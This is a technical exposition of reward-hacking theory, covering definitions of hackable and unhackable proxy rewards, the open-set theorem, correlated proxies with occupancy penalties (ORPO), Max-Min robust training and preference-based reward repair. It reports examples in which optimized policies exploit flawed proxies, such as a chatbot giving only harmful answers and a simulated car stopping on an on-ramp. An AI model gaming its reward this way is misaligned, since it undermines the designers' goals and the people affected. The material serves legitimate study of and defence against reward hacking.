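1. Some policy π* maximizes both returns. To find it, take the policies with the highest return under R₁, and among those take one with the highest return under R₂. Any policy with a still higher return under R₂ would have a lower return under R₁, which would make the pair hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ minimizes both returns.
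2. Let π_λ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, each return rises in a straight line from its minimum to its maximum.
3. Take any policy π. Exactly one mixture π_α matches its return under R₁, and exactly one mixture π_β matches its return under R₂.
4. If α is less than β, let δ be halfway between them. The mixture π_δ then has a higher return than π under R₁ and a lower one under R₂, so the pair is hackable. The same happens in reverse if α is greater than β. Hence α = β.
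5. A single number α therefore determines both returns of every policy, and both returns rise with α. The two reward functions have the same policy ordering.

For the robot that cleans only the kitchen, α is 1/3 and β is 0, which gives the gamble's probability of 1/6.

A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, so it can't depend on the result of an earlier coin toss. Suppose a robot in a hallway tosses a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right". It ends up at one end or the other, but if it tosses again at every step, it wanders back and forth. If every stationary policy is available, one of them still has the same returns as the single-toss mixture. This is because the polytope of visit counts is convex, so some stationary policy achieves the average of the two original policies' visit counts. But a smaller set of policies may not contain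 that policy, and Skalse and colleagues wanted a result for smaller sets too.

### The open-set theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it must order its policies identically. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes a policy for which every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The theorem holds for every environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever the transition probabilities.

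The proof represents policies by their visit counts. A policy with room around it gives every action a positive probability, so it visits every reachable state. Dividing the count for each action in a state by the total count for that state then recovers the policy, so two different policies of this kind always have different visit counts. The invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, then guarantees that a small patch of policies fills a small ball of visit counts.

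Return is linear in visit counts, so inside this ball the policies with the same true return as the centre lie on a flat surface, as do those with the same proxy return as the centre. If the two surfaces cross, they cut the ball into four wedges. In two of these wedges, one return is higher than at the centre and the other is lower, so any policy there makes the pair hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have a single shared surface. Its two returns must also rise in the same direction, because opposite directions would make the pair hackable. Since return is linear, rewards that agree in direction inside the ball agree everywhere.

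The wedges can be very thin. If the two rewards differ in direction by one degree, the returns disagree in only 1/180 of the ball. The pair is still hackable, although very few small policy changes would exploit the difference.

The theorem depends on linearity and doesn't hold for functions in general. Skalse's later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of tanh, a curve that rises everywhere, and ReLU, which is 0 for negative numbers and then rises in a straight line. ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value, but it never reverses the order that tanh gives. A proxy can't simplify the true reward in this way, because the return under a reward function is linear and so can't be flat over one part of the polytope and rise over another.

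Suppose a robot can stay at one of three places, with true rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1, and the designer rounds these to 0, 1 and 1. This proxy only overlooks the difference between the two better places. But if the robot tosses a coin to choose between the worst place and the best, its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. Staying at the middle place earns a true return of 0.3 and a proxy return of 1, so the proxy ranks it above the coin toss although its true return is lower. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy.

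### Restricting attention to realistic policies

A natural reply is that most policies are irrelevant because a competent training procedure would never produce them. One could consider only policies whose proxy return is within ε of the maximum, or only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is slightly below 1.

Neither restriction helps, because both sets contain open sets. If we add a small enough amount of randomness in every state to an optimal policy, the new policy and all its close neighbours lose less than ε, so the set of nearly optimal policies contains an open set. The same argument works for the other set if we start with a deterministic policy.

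The cleaning robot example shows that the damage can be substantial even here. The true reward is still [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is still [1, 1, 0], but we consider only policies whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the maximum, which is 2.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms 96 percent of the time, otherwise nothing | 1.92 | 2.88 |
| Always clean the attic and bedroom only | 2 | 2 |

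Switching to the policy in the lower row raises proxy return by 0.08 and lowers true return by 0.88. Both policies are nearly deterministic.

Skalse notes in *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* that the theorem also covers the set of policies close to a given reference policy. Capping the KL divergence from a reference policy therefore doesn't make a proxy unhackable, provided the reference policy gives every action some probability. The cap can still reduce the possible losses.

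### What "nearly every" means

If the true reward is non-trivial and every policy is available, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it is trivial, so there is nothing to optimize, or it orders policies exactly as the true reward does. Every other proxy is hackable, however small its error.

In the environment with 32 states, where visit counts vary in 96 directions, all the non-trivial unhackable proxies lie along one ray. If a reward model's errors are at all random, it will miss that ray with probability 1, so for practical purposes every learned reward is hackable.

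This is consistent with the STARC bound. When every policy is available, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable exactly when their STARC distance is 0. Hackability therefore depends only on whether the distance is zero, while the size of the distance also indicates how much harm is possible. The theorem does rule out a proxy that is both simpler than the true reward and perfectly safe.

Designers usually want a system to do one narrow task, such as washing dishes, without having to write down everything else they care about. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for the narrow task is then a proxy for a reward that expresses broad human values, and that this pair of rewards will be hackable. A designer would have to encode the broad values or accept the risk of hacking. The researchers suggest that imitating human behaviour, or optimizing under constraints, may be more promising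 than optimizing a reward alone.

### Finite policy sets

The open-set theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, because every policy in the set has others arbitrarily close to it that are outside the set. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, such as the eight choices of rooms. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward function there is another that is non-trivial, is unhackable with respect to the first, and orders the policies differently.

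We can gradually rotate the true reward until it points in the opposite direction, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. By the end, every strict preference between two policies has reversed. Returns change continuously during the rotation, so each of these pairs must tie before its order reverses. At the first such tie, the reward function has lost at least one distinction and reversed none.

The published theorem requires only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a May 2026 paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, pointed out that this is not quite enough, because the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on one line. In the two-answer chatbot example, the visit counts of the three policies do lie on a line, so any non-trivial reward function ranks the policies either from always brief to always long or in reverse.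 A non-trivial proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward must therefore rank them in the opposite order, which makes it hackable.

The problem in the proof is the requirement that the rotation avoid trivial rewards. When all the visit counts lie on a line, a single equation makes a reward trivial, so the trivial rewards form a hyperplane that every path from the true reward to its opposite must cross. If the visit counts spread in at least two directions, a reward must satisfy at least two equations to be trivial, and a path can avoid the trivial rewards. The correction is minor and most policy sets of interest satisfy the extra condition, but the condition excludes every set of only two policies.

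Sets of two policies occur in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees unhackability only on the set containing the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Comparing the starting point with the final result is reasonable, but the guarantee is much weaker than unhackability on all policies, because it doesn't cover any policy the search might produce in between.

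Unhackability also isn't transitive. Suppose the true reward ranks three policies a < b < c, a stand-in ranks them a < b = c, and a proxy ranks them a < c < b. The stand-in is unhackable with respect to both the true reward and the proxy, but those two are hackable with respect to each other because they rank b and c in opposite orders. A designer therefore can't use unhackability to chain comparisons through a stand-in, although EPIC does allow such chaining.

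Skalse concedes in *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* that the positive result is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". The proof perturbs the true reward very slightly, so the new function can be almost identical to it on the policies considered. Constructing such a proxy would require knowing the true reward nearly exactly. The guarantee also fails once the system can randomize between policies, as chatbots do whenever they sample an answer.

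Skalse and colleagues have only examples for infinite policy sets with no open subset. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 2, 1 and 1. If the set contains A and all mixtures of B and C, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. If it contains B and all mixtures of A and C, the pair is hackable, because a mixture with a one-quarter chance of A has a lower true return than B (0.5 against 1) but a higher proxy return (1.25 against 1).

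### Simplification

Unhackability allows either reward function to contain ties that the other lacks. A proxy that a designer would call simpler than the true reward should only add ties. Skalse and colleagues therefore define R₂ as a simplification of R₁ if three conditions hold:

- whenever one policy has a higher return than another under R₁, its return under R₂ is at least as high;
- policies with equal returns under R₁ also have equal returns under R₂;
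- some policies with unequal returns under R₁ have equal returns under R₂.

For the cleaning robot, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], which gives all eight choices different returns. The true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0] are an unhackable pair, but the proxy is not a simplification of the true reward, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have the same true return but different proxy returns.

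Skalse and colleagues worked through an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1, each of which moves the system to the state with the same number. The starting state is random and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₀ and π₁₁, where the subscripts give the actions taken in state 0 and state 1, in that order. There are 24 ways to strictly order these policies, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

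Visit counts explain why the other 12 are impossible. In this environment the returns always satisfy

J(π₁₁) = 1.5 · J(π₀₁) + 0.5 · J(π₁₀) − J(π₀₀).

The returns of three of the policies thus determine the return of the fourth. If π₀₀ is the worst policy, for example, π₁₁ must be better than π₀₁, so no reward function can produce the ordering π₀₀ < π₁₁ < π₀₁ < π₁₀.

The same equation limits which simplifications are possible. In the ordering π₀₀ < π₀₁ < π₁₁ < π₁₀, a designer can make π₀₀ and π₀₁ tie, for instance by giving rewards of 0 and 3 for actions 0 and 1 in state 0, and 2 and 1 for the same actions in state 1. The four returns, in the same order, are then 1, 1, 3 and 5. But making π₀₁ and π₁₁ tie without reversing any other comparison forces all four returns to be equal. Each of the 12 orderings has exactly two pairs of policies that can tie without making the whole reward trivial.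 If any three policies tie, the fourth always ties with them.

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether the true reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. They group the policies by true return and count the independent directions in which visit counts vary within the groups. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if this count is at least two less than the number of independent directions in which visit counts vary across the whole set. The more varied the policies that tie under the true reward, the less room there is to simplify it. If no policies tie, the test requires only that the visit counts not lie on one line. Their corollary for this case omits that condition and fails for two policies, because the only way to simplify the reward is to make both policies tie, which makes it trivial.

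### Errors in a model of the environment

Wrong predictions can also make a policy look better than it is. Some systems learn to act inside a world model, a learned substitute for the environment that predicts the next state after each action. Even with a perfect reward function, a policy may do well in the world model and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which is mainly about this problem, defines two transition functions as exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher return than another under the first transition function but a lower return under the second.

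The proof of the open-set theorem doesn't work for this case because it relies on return being linear in the reward. Changing the transition function changes the visit counts, so return depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities.

The 2026 proof instead treats return as a function of the policy's action probabilities. In a finite environment, this function is a ratio of two polynomials. Its gradient at each policy points in the direction in which return rises fastest. The proof then compares the gradients of two return functions at policies in an open set.

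- If the gradients at some policy point along different lines, there is a small change of policy that raises one return and lowers the other.
- If they point in exactly opposite directions, moving along either gradient has this effect.
- If they point in the same direction everywhere in the open set, the two functions must order all policies identically.

In the last case, the gradients of the two returns share a direction at every policy that gives all actions positive probability, because the behaviour of a ratio of polynomials on a small patch determines its behaviour everywhere. Any two such policies with equal returns under one reward function are connected by a path along which that return stays constant. The other return also stays constant along the path, because its gradient points the same way. Policies that tie under one function therefore tie under the other, and a further step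 shows that the rest of the ordering matches too.

It follows that if two non-trivial return functions order policies differently, then every set of policies that contains an open set includes a pair that they rank differently. This holds whether the functions come from different rewards or different transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues' result is the special case in which only the rewards differ. The corresponding result for exploitation is the case in which the rewards are perfect but the world model is not.

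The two problems are still not interchangeable. One can construct a hackable pair of rewards from any exploitable pair of transition functions by using the difference between two policies' visit counts as the proxy, but the converse can fail. Suppose the true reward function rewards action 1 and the proxy rewards action 2. The two functions then rank the policies "always take action 1" and "always take action 2" in opposite orders. But the returns of these policies don't depend on where the actions lead, so no error in the transition function could reverse their order.

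The positive result for finite sets doesn't carry over either. The 2026 paper gives an example with three policies that every transition function orders in the same way, so no imperfect model, safe or unsafe, orders them differently. Errors in the model can do no harm in this example, so it shows only that the existence theorem fails. The paper leaves open which conditions would restore the theorem.

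### How much the result matters

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and they explain why.

Their main concern is that the definition is symmetric. It counts behaviour with a high proxy return and a low true return, which designers fear, but also behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which a search on the proxy will probably never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue doing so. Simple behaviour of this kind is an exception. If a system does well by the true reward early in training, its designers may come to trust the proxy, and further optimization may then make things worse. Restricting the definition to sequences of policies with rising proxy return wouldn't remove the symmetry, because any misordered pair of policies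 already forms such a sequence.

The definition also does not account for the size of the loss. Suppose the true reward for the cleaning robot is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0.999]. With random choices available, this pair is hackable, just as it is with the proxy [1, 0, 0]. Yet no change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by more than 0.001, out of a range of 3. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticize theoretical work on misspecified objectives for rarely separating suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only misorderings with a true loss above some ε, and the 2026 paper on world models adopts a similar relaxation.

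Another weakness is that the definition doesn't account for which policies a search is likely to reach. Skalse and colleagues would like future work to weight each misordering by the probability that training encounters it. They left this out on the grounds that nobody can predict the course of training well. That is a fair reason for caution, but it means a designer can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. In experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. If the theorem carried over to those environments, every proxy with a different policy ordering would count as hackable, including those that caused no trouble.

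Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive" and propose judging a proxy relative to a reference policy instead. They have a point, because a standard that almost every proxy fails can't help an engineer choose between two reward models.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the table of cleaning rewards, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is hackable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], yet a robot that fully maximizes it cleans every room, which is also the best policy under the true reward. They also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", but the second part doesn't follow from their theorem. The theorem shows that a proxy almost certainly misorders some pair of policies, so a designer can't prove it safe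 by showing that it never does. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it, and this advice doesn't depend on the claim that learned rewards can't be safely optimized.

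## The case for judging a proxy against ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues base their alternative to strict unhackability on how designers come up with proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and writes a reward that reflects the real goal within that range. In one traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true reward is a short average commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, in normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The proxy may be badly wrong about other kinds of driving, but this matters only if optimization leads to them.

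### Correlated proxies and hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues start with a reference policy π₀, which produces the ordinary behaviour. They call a reward function R₂ an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R₁ if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = E₀[(R₁ − J₁(π₀)) · (R₂ − J₂(π₀))] / (σ₁σ₂).

E₀ is the average weighted by the reference policy's visit counts, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards with the same weights. Laidlaw and colleagues scale visit counts to add up to 1, so the return J is an average reward per step.

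Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A proxy is hackable if this happens when a policy fully maximizes it. This definition compares the end result of optimization with one fixed policy, whereas strict unhackability requires the proxy to order every pair of policies correctly.

The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were never reasonable proxies. In the two-answer chatbot example, suppose the reference policy gives brief and long answers equally often. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is then −1. Maximizing the proxy lowers the true return, but Laidlaw and colleagues would call it a bad reward function rather than a hacked proxy. To count as hacking, the outcome must also be worse than under the reference policy, so a mediocre result doesn't qualify if the engineers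 would have done no better by keeping that policy.

The 99 percent accurate reward model from the best-of-n example easily meets the requirement, because its correlation with the true reward on the untrained chatbot's answers is 0.83. It is also hackable, because a chatbot that maximizes it gives only harmful answers, which lowers the true reward from 0.39 to −1.

Other researchers have required a proxy to differ from the true reward by at most some constant in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues object that realistic proxies often violate this. When they trained self-driving cars on average speed, a car learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Highway traffic sped up because nobody was merging, but the commutes of the cars stuck on the ramp grew without limit, so no constant could bound the error. The error barely affects the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, however,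 because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp.

The definition also fits learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's data is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. In the best-of-n example, the mean squared error is 0.09, about 35 percent of the variance, so r is at least 0.65. Ordinary supervised training therefore tends to produce correlated proxies, as long as its labels reflect the true reward.

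### How the error can grow as behaviour changes

The proxy's error is e = R₂ − R₁. Engineers can estimate this error on the reference policy's behaviour, for example by having graders mark a sample of its answers. They want to know how large the average error could be under a new policy. The reference policy's visit counts are μ₀, the new policy's are μ, and the average error under the reference policy is ē.

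1. The average error under the new policy equals ē + Σ(μ − μ₀)(e − ē), summed over all states and actions. Subtracting ē inside the sum changes nothing, because μ and μ₀ both add up to 1.
2. Dividing one factor by √μ₀ and multiplying the other by it turns the sum into Σ[(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀] · [√μ₀(e − ē)], the dot product of two lists.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of the second list is σₑ, the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. The squared length of the first is Σ(μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, which is the chi-squared divergence χ² of μ from μ₀.

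Hence

average error under the new policy ≤ ē + σₑ · √χ².

The first term, ē, is how much the proxy overrates ordinary behaviour on average. It does no harm by itself because it applies equally to the reference policy. The standard deviation σₑ measures how unevenly the proxy errs across ordinary actions, and an optimizer can exploit this unevenness. The last factor, √χ², measures how far behaviour has moved, and it weights moves towards rare behaviour far more heavily. For example, raising an action's share from 10 percent to 20 percent contributes 0.1 to χ², while raising it from 0.01 percent to 10.01 percent contributes 100.

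If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, μ₀ is zero there, χ² is infinite, and the inequality gives no limit. This is unavoidable, because data from the reference policy contain no information about the proxy's error on such an action.

In the best-of-n example, the error is 3 on harmful answers and 0 on others, so ē = 0.03 and σₑ is about 0.30. Subtracting the largest possible error from the proxy reward gives a lower bound on the true reward.

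| Samples per prompt | χ² | Average proxy reward | Floor under true reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 39.5 | 1.63 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

An engineer who knows ē and σₑ, but not which answers the reward model overrates, can still be sure that choosing the best of 6 or 20 samples improves on the untrained chatbot's 0.39. With 100 samples the engineer can't be sure of this, and the chatbot in fact does much worse.

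### A lower bound on true improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same argument to standardized rewards, from which they subtract the reference policy's average and which they divide by the standard deviation. They take as the error the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward. This error averages zero under the reference policy, and its variance is 1 − r². Rearranging the inequality gives

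(J₁(π) − J₁(π₀))/σ₁ ≥ (1/r) · [(J₂(π) − J₂(π₀))/σ₂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The left-hand side is the improvement in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The right-hand side depends on the true reward only through r. In the best-of-n example, this bound implies a true reward of at least 0.70 with 6 samples and at least −0.31 with 100.

Since nobody can maximize the left-hand side directly, Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the right-hand side. This amounts to maximizing

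J₂(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ₂√(1 − r²).

A better correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that exactly maximizes this objective can't have a lower true return than the reference policy. This rules out hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy under both rewards, but the bound is never positive. They therefore rely on experiments to show that the method can raise true return.

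### Visit counts or action probabilities

Applying the bound means changing the usual KL penalty to compare visit counts instead of action probabilities and to use chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

A small change in action probabilities can change behaviour a great deal. Suppose a system starts in a good state and has a 1 percent chance at each step of making a mistake that leaves it permanently in a bad state. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. If the chance of a mistake rises to 2 percent, that share rises to 66 percent. The KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but √χ² between the two distributions of discounted time across states is 0.33. Laidlaw and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation of diabetes treatment. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference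 policy looked similar to it at each step, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee improvement in general. The proof covers any increasing function of any divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy on the penalized proxy but has a lower true return. The environment depends on the penalty, so a penalty on action probabilities may still work in a particular environment.

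In standard chatbot training, comparing visit counts is the same as comparing response probabilities, because the chatbot gives one response to each prompt and has no influence on which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ when developers train chatbots over long conversations or with tools.

The reason to prefer chi-squared divergence to KL divergence is that it increases much more when a policy makes rare behaviour common. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times and the new policy gives it 10 percent of the time. The KL divergence is about 1.1 nats, roughly the same as from choosing the best of 7 samples, while the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. A KL penalty can therefore be too weak to stop a policy from exploiting a rare but very large error.

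### Experiments with penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulation and three other realistic settings. In a simulated pandemic, a policy sets the lockdown level, and the proxy leaves out the political damage that some decisions cause. In the diabetes simulation, a policy administers insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the chatbot setting, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. The reference policies imitate a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller. For the chatbot, the reference policy is the model before this stage of training.

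In large environments, nobody can calculate visit counts exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with this ratio, updates the policy, and repeats the process.

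The table shows the median true return over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best in each case. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
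| Chi-squared, action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, visits to states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| Chi-squared, visits to states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL, visits to states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared, visits to states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to hacking in every case, although the proxy correlated with the true reward under every reference policy. There is good evidence for comparing policies by visit counts rather than action probabilities. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, penalties on action probabilities led to essentially no improvement over the reference policy, while penalties on visit counts led to clear improvement. In the traffic simulation, the difference between the two penalties was small.

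The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. KL gave the best result in the pandemic simulation, and the gap was small in most other comparisons. Chi-squared was easier to tune for the chatbot. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, over a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model compare the trained chatbot's answers with the reference policy's. With chi-squared, the trained chatbot won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons in all five runs. With KL, the median was 51.5 percent, but in one run the chatbot hacked the proxy and won only 12 percent.

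Choosing the best penalty strength in the table required the true reward, which engineers don't have in practice. The wrong strength can give poor results. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, set to a quarter of its best strength, gave a true return of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty.

A very strong penalty wasn't always safe either. In the glucose simulation, the strongest version of the same penalty gave −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy. At that strength, λ equals σ₂, which is enough for any positively correlated proxy, so exact optimization could not have produced this result. Training must have failed to maximize its objective or to estimate the divergence accurately. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't fully cover the policies that engineers can train in practice.

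### Training against every sufficiently correlated reward

The lower bound is looser than it needs to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case exactly. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The smallest possible gain in true return, also in standard deviations, is

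r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Changing the policy shifts its visit counts by a vector of length √χ², weighted by how often the reference policy visits each state and action. The part of this shift along the proxy has length g, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward determines how much true reward that part contributes. In the worst case, the part of the true reward uncorrelated with the proxy points directly opposite the rest of the shift.

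In the best-of-n example, this formula gives exactly the chatbot's true reward when the chatbot chooses from 5 or more samples. With three kinds of answer, only two reward functions have the right average, standard deviation and correlation, and the formula uses the less favourable one. From 5 samples upwards, that is the true reward function. With 2 samples, the true reward function is the more favourable one, so the chatbot's true reward is 0.61, while the formula gives 0.58. With more kinds of answer, many reward functions fit, and the true one will usually be more favourable than the worst of them.

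Liu and colleagues compared their method, which they call Max-Min, with ORPO. They standardized all returns so that the reference policy scores zero.

| Setting | True return, ORPO | True return, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
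| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min greatly improved the worst case, but its true return was lower in traffic and for the chatbot because it prepares for rewards less favourable than the real one. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO hacked the proxy, falling below the reference policy, while Max-Min didn't. Most of that difference came from training the discriminator more thoroughly, since ORPO scored 1.18 with the same extra training. With its original training, ORPO's discriminator had underestimated how unusual some of the policy's behaviour was.

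Every worst case in the table is negative, while the reference policy's is zero. So none of these policies is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy, even though the method aims to provide that guarantee. The figures also leave out behaviour that the reference policy never shows, for which the worst case has no limit.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This leaves far fewer reward functions to guard against. Its worst cases within this smaller set were positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When Liu and colleagues instead used the features of the actual true reward, some of which were missing from training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the method's assurance depends on which features are listed.

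Both methods also need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the proxy's real correlation is that high. If a policy beats the reference policy on the proxy, assuming too high a correlation can make it look safe when it isn't, while assuming too low a correlation only makes its worst case look worse than it is.

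### The cost of staying near the reference policy

The proxy's gain stops growing once the policy earns the highest possible proxy reward, but χ² can keep growing. In the best-of-n example, the highest proxy reward is 2, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the reference policy's average, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can't certify any improvement once χ² exceeds about 30. A policy that always gives one kind of answer reaches this limit if that kind makes up about 3 percent of the reference policy's answers. The bound therefore can't justify always giving a rarer kind of answer, even if that kind is excellent.

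How much improvement the penalty prevents depends on the environment. Training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement was available. In the traffic and glucose environments, training with the best penalty achieved about 85 percent of it. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 21 percent, probably because good lockdown policies differ a lot from the ones in the reference data. The method is therefore much more useful for improving a decent existing policy than for finding behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

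The definition of hacking also depends on the reference policy. In the best-of-n example, true reward peaks at 0.84 with 6 samples and falls to 0.64 with 20. By this definition, the chatbot hasn't hacked the proxy at 20 samples, because its true reward is still above the reference policy's 0.39. Hacking starts only at 37 samples. A designer with a poor reference policy could lose most of the possible benefit of optimization without ever observing hacking in this sense.

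### Repairing the proxy

New feedback can let a policy move further from the reference policy, because it can correct the proxy where the optimized policy actually goes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes Preference-Based Reward Repair, which keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a policy optimizes the corrected proxy, people compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, and their preferences update the correction. The reference policy can be far from optimal, because it is used for comparison and doesn't limit where the new policy can go.

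In the best-of-n example, only 2 percent of random pairs of the untrained chatbot's answers contain a harmful answer. If one answer in each pair comes from a chatbot that fully maximizes the proxy, every pair contains a harmful answer, so graders would find the error almost immediately.

A preference alone doesn't show whether the proxy overrated the worse behaviour or underrated the better one. The method favours the first explanation, because most known cases of hacking involve rewards that are too high. It keeps the correction small where the proxy already matches the graders' preferences, and otherwise tends to lower the reward of the behaviour they rejected. These tendencies fade over successive rounds, so the method can eventually correct a proxy that sets rewards too low.

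The accompanying theorem applies to a variant of the method that explores more widely, in finite environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The variant's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and at the same rate, up to constants, as the regret of an earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy. The theorem therefore shows that starting from a flawed proxy does no lasting harm, but it does not show that doing so helps.

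In experiments on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the proxy, and it needed substantially fewer preferences. A simulated grader provided those preferences, judging by the true reward with some random noise. Real graders would have to recognize an exploit when they saw it, and somebody would have to run the exploiting policy to show them, which is easier in a simulator than with patients.

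## Misordered policies and large losses are different things

The open-set theorem and the soundness of STARC are consistent, although they can seem to conflict. The open-set theorem implies that a proxy that differs even slightly from the true reward is hackable, meaning that it misorders some pair of policies, but the theorem does not bound the resulting loss. Soundness limits the loss from every misordered pair, however many there are, so such a proxy can cause only a small regret.

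### A disc of policies

Suppose the achievable visit counts form a disc of radius 1. The true reward and the proxy are arrows of length 1 in the plane of the disc, 5 degrees apart. One example is a machine that makes a single decision, the setting of a dial, and may choose the setting at random. The true reward for setting φ is cos φ, which is highest at 0° and lowest at 180°. The proxy is cos(φ − 5°), so it is highest at 5°. (A real dial with finitely many notches gives a many-sided polygon that is nearly a disc.)

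The true return runs from −1 to 1, a range of 2. The figures that follow are calculated from this invented example, not taken from any paper.

A machine that fully maximizes the proxy chooses 5° and gets a true return of cos 5°, or 0.996. The best setting gets 1, so the loss is 0.004, about 0.2 percent of the range.

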